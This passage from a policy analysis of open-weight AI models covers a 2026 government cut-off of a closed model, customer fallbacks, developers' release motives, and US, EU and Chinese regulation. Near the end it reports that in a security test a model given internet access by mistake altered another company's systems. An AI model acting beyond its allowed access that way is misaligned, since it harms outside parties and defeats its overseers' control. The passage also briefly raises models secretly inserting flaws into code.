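The easiest substitute was another closed model. Customers could use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 without a new contract, and The Next Web (*Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*) named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best model still available. Even some foreign governments looked first to another American company. Japanese institutions had used an earlier version of Mythos, and Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences.

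Asian developers also offered replacements. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Later that month, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security launched systems that they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Large models take a long time to train, so customers were lucky that GLM-5.2 was ready when Fable 5 became unavailable.

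All these fallbacks were much weaker than Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports Elo scores on a benchmark in which models write spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. By the usual Elo formula, Fable's work would beat Opus's about 79 per cent of the time and GLM's about 86 per cent. A customer who had lost Fable 5 was therefore not much worse off with GLM-5.2, an open model, than with Opus 4.8, a closed one.

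### Whether open models gained users

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) counted the tokens that developers sent to each company's models on OpenRouter in the four weeks around the cut-off. It concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the counts support only a weaker claim.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
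| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

Anthropic's share of traffic fell by about three percentage points after the cut-off. But the combined share of the five Chinese companies, which publish the weights of most of their models, also fell over the month, from 66.8 per cent to 65.8 per cent. Z.ai took most of its gain from the other four. Anthropic's traffic was 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before it released Fable 5.

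The zeros for Z.ai are also misleading, because they leave out its older model, GLM-5.1. With that model included, Z.ai's share rose from about 2 per cent to 7. Judging by the daily counts, people seem to have come more for GLM-5.2 than to replace Fable 5. In the three days after the cut-off, traffic to GLM-5.1 fell from its usual 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was also low on the Monday. On Tuesday 16 June, when GLM-5.2 reached the platform, GLM-5.1's traffic jumped to 231 billion, and within days nearly all of it had moved to the new model.

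Some experts told Chen and Soni that the American restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2. That is plausible, since the cut-off gave Z.ai a lot of free publicity, but GLM-5.2 launched in the same week, so the effects of the two events are nearly impossible to separate. Four weeks of data would also miss any company or government that decided in June to change suppliers but needed until autumn to do so. Later growth is no easier to attribute to the cut-off, because Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before it happened.

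### Developers that refused customers

In the earlier cases, the model's developer itself decided to cut users off. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access from 9 July. It had never officially served the country, but many developers there had found ways to use its models. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were offering free tokens and help with switching to their models. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses, so the larger customers did not necessarily lose access.

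A year later, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other hosts and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. After the sale to OpenAI fell through, the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access. Cognition later built its own coding model on an open-weight base, much as Anysphere did for Cursor.

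The Windsurf case is the closest to an ordinary use of market power. Anthropic, which supplied Windsurf but also competed with it through Claude Code, withheld access to Claude that Windsurf needed. Another closed developer could replace much of what Windsurf lost, but Windsurf's users had often chosen the product specifically for Claude.

In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. A subsidiary in Singapore could lose access to Claude because of its parent company. Anthropic argued that such companies might have to share data with their governments or help rivals distil its models. Customers like these now usually use open-weight models, though Anthropic later detected proxy traffic that shows many Chinese companies still wanted Claude.

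### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 a customer excluded its AI provider. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The two sides were still in court in June, when the Commerce Department issued its order. Axios described Anthropic as being on one list as too dangerous for the government to use and on another as too dangerous for foreigners.

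The Pentagon had other closed suppliers, since in 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. With an open-weight model, it could have ignored the developer's objections, which would have weakened Anthropic's power over it. That would also have removed one of the few outside limits on what an army does with AI, so people who fear concentrated power have reason to be uneasy.

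Open weights offer little protection to a military contractor that loses Claude because its customer distrusts Anthropic. The contractor could switch to an open-weight model, but the customer can forbid that model just as easily, and would be especially likely to forbid a Chinese one.

### What the insurance is worth

Keeping an open-weight model as a fallback works like insurance: the customer pays every year and gets something back only if the main supplier fails. The yearly value is

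V = p × L × r − c

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss it would cause without a fallback, r is the share of that loss the fallback would recover, and c is the yearly cost of keeping the fallback ready. If the chance is 5 per cent, the loss $2 million and the recovered share 70 per cent, the insurance is worth $70,000 a year before that cost.

Much of the work of replacing a withdrawn model is tedious preparation. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises clients to find every program that might call the withdrawn models, including those that automatically adopt the latest version. It also advises them to check their promises to customers, their rules on handling data and any regulations for their industry before switching.

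A company that waits until a cut-off to set up a fallback may be too late. A former Hugging Face manager told Chen and Soni that moving a large company's AI systems usually takes several months, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. Suppose a fallback recovers 70 per cent of losses once it is running but takes ten days to set up. Over an 18-day cut-off, it would recover only 31 per cent of losses, making it worth $31,000 as insurance instead of $70,000.

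Keeping hardware idle is too expensive for most companies. The 18 data-centre chips that Kimi K3 needs cost about $315,000 a year. At the same odds, that expense makes sense only if a cut-off would cost over $9 million. It is cheaper to store a copy of the weights, test it now and then, and rent a host's machines when necessary. A company can also use the open model every day for work it does well. Gordon puts the price of a million output tokens at $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $50 for Fable 5, so a fallback in regular use may well pay for itself.

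The main alternative is a second closed supplier. If its better model would recover 85 per cent of the loss and the open model would recover 70 per cent, the open model is the better choice only if the chance of the second supplier disappearing at the same time as the first is above about 18 per cent. For an American company that has quarrelled with one developer, that chance is surely much lower. If the company already has a second closed supplier and puts the chance of losing both at 10 per cent, adding an open model is worth only $7,000 a year before costs.

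A foreign ministry that relies on two American models has to consider that Washington could order every American developer to cut it off, in which case it would almost certainly lose both. This fear is plausible, because while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

### What downloaded weights do not protect

Nobody can take back downloaded weights, but users may still have trouble running them. A hosting provider is subject to the laws of the country it operates in, and it may not have enough capacity when thousands of customers lose the same closed model and switch at once. In July, Moonshot ran out of capacity because of Kimi K3's popularity alone.

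A customer that runs a model itself instead of using a host needs its own chips, which export controls can cut off. Licences can also restrict who may host a model. Moonshot can turn down a large host that wants to sell Kimi K3, but anyone may serve GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, so hosts don't need to deal with a company the US government has blacklisted.

An open-weight fallback also becomes outdated, and Beijing could limit foreign access to newer Chinese versions. Some organisations cannot use this fallback at all. An analyst told Chen and Soni that banks and other regulated businesses in Europe and the United States may have clients who refuse Chinese models at any price.

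### How often this happens

These cases show how customers respond to being cut off, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. All of them made the news, and a small business losing its account without explanation usually doesn't, so the true number is certainly higher. The risk also varies widely between customers. For example, Anthropic will refuse a company with a Chinese parent, but its ownership rules are unlikely to affect a Canadian dental practice.

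Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a government has once made a leading developer withdraw a model worldwide, the kind of event that could affect any user. One such event in nearly four years is statistically consistent with anything from a 0.7 per cent yearly chance to an average of one and a half events a year. At the low end, the insurance in the example is worth under $10,000. The count also depends on the definition. Users in Italy might count two events, because OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023 in response to an order from the Italian data regulator.

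The size of the loss is just as uncertain. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's judgement that direct losses in June were limited because companies had had only three days to build Fable 5 into their work. The same order issued a year after a release would do far more damage.

The chance of a repeat depends partly on why the government issued the order. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that it was probably a response to a security problem and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, is more critical of the government, noting that it had reviewed Fable 5 before release and was already fighting the model's maker in court. If Christakis is right, better procedures for testing models could make a repeat less likely. If the government was partly retaliating against the company, a developer's customers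 also have to worry about its relations with the White House.

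## What firms and governments say and do about open release

A customer who keeps an open-weight model as a fallback needs someone to keep publishing better ones. Training a frontier open-weight model costs about $200 million, according to Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*

Companies mostly release open-weight models because they are behind or because they make their money from something else. Those reasons are sound, but they probably wouldn't persuade a company that was far ahead of its competitors. The Chinese and US governments both say they support open models, but China is also building the means to stop their release, and US support has so far consisted mostly of statements.

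### What a developer gives up

If a leading developer's answers are worth $10 each to customers and the best open model's are worth $8, the developer can charge $2.50 for an answer that costs $0.50 to produce, making a $2 profit. If it published the weights, any host could sell the same answers at cost, and that profit would disappear. A developer whose model is no better than the best open one has no such profit to lose.

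How much a firm loses by publishing a model depends on how far the model is ahead of the best one already published. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, made a similar point in March 2024, when the company's models were still closed. Kotasthane and colleagues quote Yang as saying that open-sourcing a leading model would "very likely be irrational", and that laggards might do it because their models were worth nothing otherwise. In August 2025, after publishing Kimi K2, Yang called the decision a mixture of belief and market strategy, saying that openness did not improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up building a legal assistant on K2. Yang had a product to defend both times, but Moonshot's conduct is consistent with both remarks.

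Low training costs are a weaker explanation for open release. DeepSeek reported spending only $294,000 on training R1, but that figure excludes the cost of training the base model. Low costs explain how a company can afford to give a model away, but not why it would want to.

### Selling chips and cloud services

A company can also profit from a free model by selling what people need to run it. Publishing pays if

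m × s × D > C

where C is what the model costs the company, D is the extra spending on chips or cloud services that the model causes, s is the company's share of that spending, and m is its profit margin. Take a $200 million model. A chipmaker with a 50 per cent margin and 80 per cent of the market needs it to cause $500 million of extra spending. A cloud company with a 30 per cent margin and a fifth of the market needs $3.3 billion. (The margins and shares are invented.) Only extra spending counts, since a customer who moves from a closed model to an open one may end up using the same chips.

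Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights increase competition, cut costs and keep customers from being locked into one provider. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents them out, so both gain when more organisations run their own models. Nvidia also publishes the weights of its own model Nemotron 3 Ultra.

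The same motive explains Alibaba's open releases less fully. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for training and inference, which Alibaba's cloud business sells. Cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to developers building on Qwen. But Alibaba keeps its largest flagship models, the Max series, closed, so it evidently prefers to sell its best model even though it has a cloud business that benefits from open release.

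Amazon earns money from hosting whichever model its customers choose. It rents out computing power for open models, sells Claude through Bedrock and owns a stake in Anthropic. Publishing Ergo therefore put little of Amazon's revenue at risk, especially as the model was nearly six months behind the frontier.

### Meta's letter and what followed

Meta made the best-known case for openness in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. In a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg complained that Apple's control of its phones had constrained Meta's apps, and said he wanted to avoid depending on a rival's AI in the same way. He argued that if Llama became a standard, as the Linux operating system had, outsiders would improve it and make it cheaper to run. Meta also did not sell access to models, so giving one away cost it little revenue.

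The letter seems to have described Meta's interests fairly honestly, because Meta's conduct changed when those interests did. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, for safety reasons. Meta now sells access to models such as Muse Ember, and hosts with over $20 million in revenue need its agreement to serve Muse Spark Open. Safety does not explain this rule very well, because exempting smaller hosts means it does nothing to keep a dangerous model from criminals. The rule does protect Meta's sales of access to its models.

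OpenAI moved slightly the other way, toward open release. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. But gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, so it competed with other companies' open models more than with OpenAI's best product.

### Reputation and wary customers

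Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that closed source gives only a temporary advantage, and that contributing to open source "earns us respect". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could help them find investors and staff. It is hard to test whether open release brings in recruits, since a good closed model also attracts them. DeepSeek has acted more consistently with its chief executive's words than most firms, keeping the MIT licence even though this lets other hosts undercut its service. It may not continue to do so, because it reportedly raised $15 billion in October and its new investors will presumably want revenue.

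Publishing weights also helps a company reach customers who would never send their data to a foreign service. Z.ai needs this more than most companies, since it is on a US trade blacklist. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and, according to *the daily driver* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese AI, charged about a sixth of GPT-5.5's price for its own service.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Lambert as saying that many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models come from China. Without the training data, nobody can rule out that a model will insert hidden flaws into the code it writes.

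### Whether chip shortages explain Chinese openness

A common view is that Chinese companies publish weights because they have too few chips to serve everyone themselves. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions in July seems to fit this view well. Webster lists the chip shortage as one reason for openness. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that the shortage also prompted many of the methods that Chinese developers later published.

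Kotasthane and colleagues reject chip shortages as the main explanation for Chinese companies' open releases. They report that Chinese cloud companies have had unused inference capacity. They also argue that if shortages caused openness, the companies with the fewest chips would publish the most. But Alibaba, which has the most chips of any Chinese cloud company, publishes more than anyone, and smaller start-ups have often tried to keep their models closed. Meta also published Llama without facing a chip shortage.

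This shows that companies may publish models without a chip shortage, but the shortage may still have influenced Moonshot. Alibaba and Meta had other businesses that gained from free models, whereas Moonshot has no large cloud business. If the shortage did influence Moonshot, selling China more chips would help the company train stronger models while removing one of its reasons to publish them.

### A strategy of dependence?

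The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee see Chinese open release as a state strategy to make other countries dependent. They quote a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees add that leading Chinese developers lose a lot of money and survive with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

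*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes two feedback loops. In the first, wide use of open models improves them, which attracts more users. In the second, Chinese factories use the models and produce data that outsiders cannot get.

The directive is good evidence of what the state wants from open models, but weaker evidence of why companies publish them. Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the government was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think Beijing may have amplified a trend it did not start. They also describe fierce competition, with 820 language models registered in China by early 2026 and prices falling towards zero. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that government support played a substantial part but was not the only cause, and that it may not continue.

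Published weights are poorly suited to creating dependence because the developer cannot withdraw them. A developer can more easily keep customers who build everything around its cloud, but Kotasthane and colleagues think this kind of lock-in is still at an early stage.

### What came of Beijing's talks

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "open source and openness" deserved encouragement. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness against security and control, although some listeners thought the speech settled the matter. The phrase, Webster notes, goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models, and Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a clampdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because China already watches its internet closely.

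Chinese officials had been discussing limits for weeks. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones, according to people familiar with them. Officials also discussed making theft of AI technology a national security offence. They were worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers could release basic tools after a simple filing, but would be barred from publishing the most sensitive models or allowed to offer them only within China.

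The result so far is much milder. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that open-source releases will get licences almost automatically and that anything already public is exempt. Companies can also sell access to their models through apps and APIs (connections that let other software use the model) without a licence.

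Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before exporting a listed technology. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that the two companies completed registration within a week and gained the right to publish models and license them abroad.

According to the same account, the thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion weights, or a capability among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the second. An efficient model can be trained on a lot of data without reaching the first, since a model that uses 55 billion weights per token would need about 300 trillion tokens of training to get there. The third moves with the frontier, so it will always cover the models that matter most for exclusive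 capability.

A government that grants licences automatically can stop doing so. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point about China in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), where she argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but has made clear that it can.

Kotasthane and colleagues expected graduated restrictions to begin around late 2028. By then, they thought, a few large companies would dominate the Chinese market, foreign customers would find it hard to leave, and other countries' open models would be holding down American prices without China's help. They considered it likely that one restriction would be a six-month delay between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. With that delay, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about eight months behind the frontier on publication instead of two, and Amazon's Ergo would have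 been closer to it. The leverage Beijing gained would depend on how quickly developers elsewhere filled the gap.

### Washington's support

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a supportive environment for open models and let developers decide whether to release them. The administration did this partly for foreign policy reasons. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the US government sees geostrategic value in advanced open-weight models, since whoever supplies them may set standards for the rest of the world.

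A year later, the White House published a national security technology strategy with 15 critical areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that artificial intelligence was one of them, with 12 subfields, but that the 24-page document mentioned neither open weights nor open-source software development. The omission is limited evidence of the government's position, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the subfields are technical ones such as robotics and planning, whereas openness is a choice about release. A separate AI plan was also still to come. A month before the strategy came out, Michael Kratsios, who heads the office behind it, had named open-weight models as part of the AI ecosystem that the United States supports.

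Funding is a better test of support for open release than public statements are. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced about $152 million over several years for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models. That is less than the estimated cost of training one frontier open-weight model. The House committees found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete with the Chinese models on price and performance, and recommended building one. Amazon published Ergo eleven days after their report, so the finding may already be a little out of date.

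### Europe and the middle powers

Governments that cannot afford to compete at the frontier often see open weights as a route to independence. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of such efforts, counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train a model from scratch, 19 build on another developer's open weights, and four do both. More than half of those 40 therefore rely on a base model published by a developer elsewhere.

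CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. Kotasthane and colleagues similarly advise India to use several countries' models and develop its own strengths in applications, data and fine-tuning. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but following them would not give these governments control over whether the next base model is released. The 17 projects that start from scratch have that control, though their models are usually weaker.

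### Signs of closing

Speeches and open letters show what a company or government wants its audience to believe. They can accidentally reveal a motive, as Zuckerberg's remark about revenue did. They don't reveal private pressure from a government, or what a company would do in a situation it has never faced. Licences and prices are better evidence, because a company that gets them wrong loses customers.

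| Developer | Earlier practice | Practice by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama: companies with over 700 million monthly users needed permission | Muse Spark Open: hosts with over $20 million in revenue need an agreement; other models for sale only |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: the largest commercial users had to display the model's name | Kimi K3: hosts with over $20 million in revenue need an agreement |
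| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: MIT licence, no conditions on size | GLM-5.3: security review for companies above $10 billion |
| DeepSeek | MIT licence, very low prices | MIT licence, output prices 2.3 to 4.6 times as high |
| Alibaba | Smaller Qwen models open, Max models closed | The same, with Qwen4-Max closed |

The House committees take the new licences as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to profit from the dependence they created. The table partly supports this, since Moonshot and Meta now restrict the companies that could sell their models for less than they do. But Alibaba has long kept its flagship models closed, and Amazon and OpenAI have become more open.

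DeepSeek's higher prices are weak evidence of market power while other hosts can serve the same weights, and a licence that controls hosts matters little if the developer keeps its prices low. Higher prices combined with such a licence would matter, because large hosts would then need the developer's permission to undercut it. Among the developers in the table, DeepSeek has so far only raised its prices, while Moonshot has only adopted a licence that controls hosts.

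### If a publisher took the lead

Most of these motives would weaken for a developer that took the lead at the frontier. It would have no stronger rival to undercut, and wary customers would put up with more to get the best model. Publishing would now cost it the $2 an answer. If the developer were Chinese, Beijing could also require a licence, because the model would be among the world's top ten. Prestige would still be a reason to publish, though a leading closed model also brings prestige.

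The best counterexample is Llama 3.1, which matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index when Meta published it. Meta did not sell access to models at the time. Nvidia might publish a comparably strong model today, since it would still profit from selling chips, although it might hesitate to give away a model better than those its customers sell.

Llama 3.1 had also only matched other leading models. When several developers are tied and compete hard on price, none of them can earn much more by keeping its weights private, so they lose little by publishing them. A developer has the most to lose by publishing when it has a clear lead, which is also the only time it has an exclusive capability to share.

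## Laws and proposals that could restrict open weights

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States bans the open release of model weights. The rules in force mostly require testing and paperwork from developers of the largest models. The US bills that have advanced furthest would stop the government and its suppliers from using Chinese models, which would do little to weaken open models as a check on monopoly. A ban on commercial use of Chinese models, which the White House was considering in August, would weaken that check much more.

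### How a law can limit open release

A law can restrict open release without mentioning it, by giving developers duties they can carry out only if they control the model, such as shutting it down, monitoring how people use it and correcting faults after release. A developer can do this for a model that runs only on its own servers, but not for weights that thousands of people have copied, so it can comply only by not publishing the weights.

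Liability for other people's misuse can discourage developers from publishing weights by raising their expected costs. For example, a developer might expect publication to bring in $50 million of cloud profits, but see a 1 per cent chance that someone will use the model to cause $10 billion of damage. If it had to pay for the damage, its expected cost would be $100 million, so it would keep the weights private. A closed developer under the same rule could reduce its risk by blocking suspicious customers.

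From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a directive that makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The exemption protects a university that releases a model, but it may not cover a company that publishes one to attract cloud customers.

Export controls require a licence to send listed technology abroad. US rules exempt technology that is already public, so a control on weights normally affects private transfers of closed models but not open downloads. If a control did cover publication, developers would have to check who was downloading their models. An essay in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse.

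Governments can also act against particular suppliers. A supplier ban prohibits anyone from using models from named companies or countries. A procurement rule restricts only what public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, may buy.

### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation, but not the other two.

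This exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the threshold, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 was about as capable but took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By the usual rule of thumb, Amazon's Ergo would cross the threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens.

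Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it restricts use based on the user's size or requires a separate commercial agreement. On that reading, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open do not qualify, no matter how little computing their training took, but DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models can. The rule therefore slightly favours licences that let hosts compete freely.

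None of these duties forbids publication, and a company that can spend $200 million on a model can afford the tests. It is harder to reduce risks when anyone can remove the safeguards. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer of open weights could do little more than delete its own download page. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. If regulators insisted on safeguards that users cannot remove after publication, the Act could block the most capable open releases without being amended.

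### American state laws

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have put more pressure on open weights than any state law that followed. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and to take reasonable care that neither it nor its derivatives caused a disaster, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

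After open-source developers objected, legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But the original developer would still have been responsible for derivatives unless someone had spent over $10 million on further training. A developer could therefore have been held responsible for a version that a stranger fine-tuned for $1,800. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger.

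The laws that came after it are mainly about disclosure:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must explain how the developer protects its *unreleased* weights, so the law plainly allows for release.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version would have prohibited deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have blocked some open releases, but the final law has no such prohibition.
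- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

An open-weight developer can do all of this and still publish its weights. Its incident reports will be less complete than a closed developer's, because it cannot see what most users do. An auditor could check what the developer did before release, but little of what happened afterwards.

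The California law may not cover Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The law's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which Ergo would reach only with about 300 trillion training tokens. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The export rule of 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule that required licences for the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a strong open release would have freed some closed developers from the licence requirement.

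*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the control system. The exclusion is defensible, though, because a licence requirement does not keep a file from foreigners who can already download it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the rule provides no evidence of what controls on weights would do in practice.

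A stricter rule would have to cover publication itself, which might violate the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody reads them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

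### The testing framework and its exemption

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models. Classified benchmarks of hacking ability determine which models count as "covered frontier models" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may help choose those partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The order creates no mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models (quoted in Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

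In August, three people familiar with the policy said that the White House's framework for vetting AI models would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies, and it is unclear how the framework treats Chinese ones. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not establish which models it covers.

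The exemption helps followers a little. If reviews delayed closed models by 30 days and open ones came out on schedule, the open models' lag would shrink by a month. But the framework also lets the government and its chosen partners use a new model before everyone else, when its capabilities are most exclusive.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. During a security test, a testing company's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt the newer model, for that reason, from tests that the older one would face.

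### Bans, lists and labels for Chinese models

The proposals that could most weaken open models as a check on monopoly apply only to Chinese models. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese developers could face sanctions if they had stolen American technology through distillation. An essay in Lawfare also mentions talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. In late August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models despite protests from Nvidia and others, according to *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly* (Hess, 2026).

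None of this had happened by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to a listed company, but Americans can still use models the company gives away.

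By November officials were discussing a much milder measure. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. Airbnb felt the need to respond that its AI work ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which suggests that disclosure could change some decisions, though probably few where the Chinese model is much cheaper.

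Procurement bans have advanced further. According to Zhou, the China FIREWALL Act, introduced by two House members on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Department of Defense to prohibit models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. It would also cover derivatives made by fine-tuning, distilling, merging or compressing those models, including a version of Qwen that an American company had adapted and renamed.

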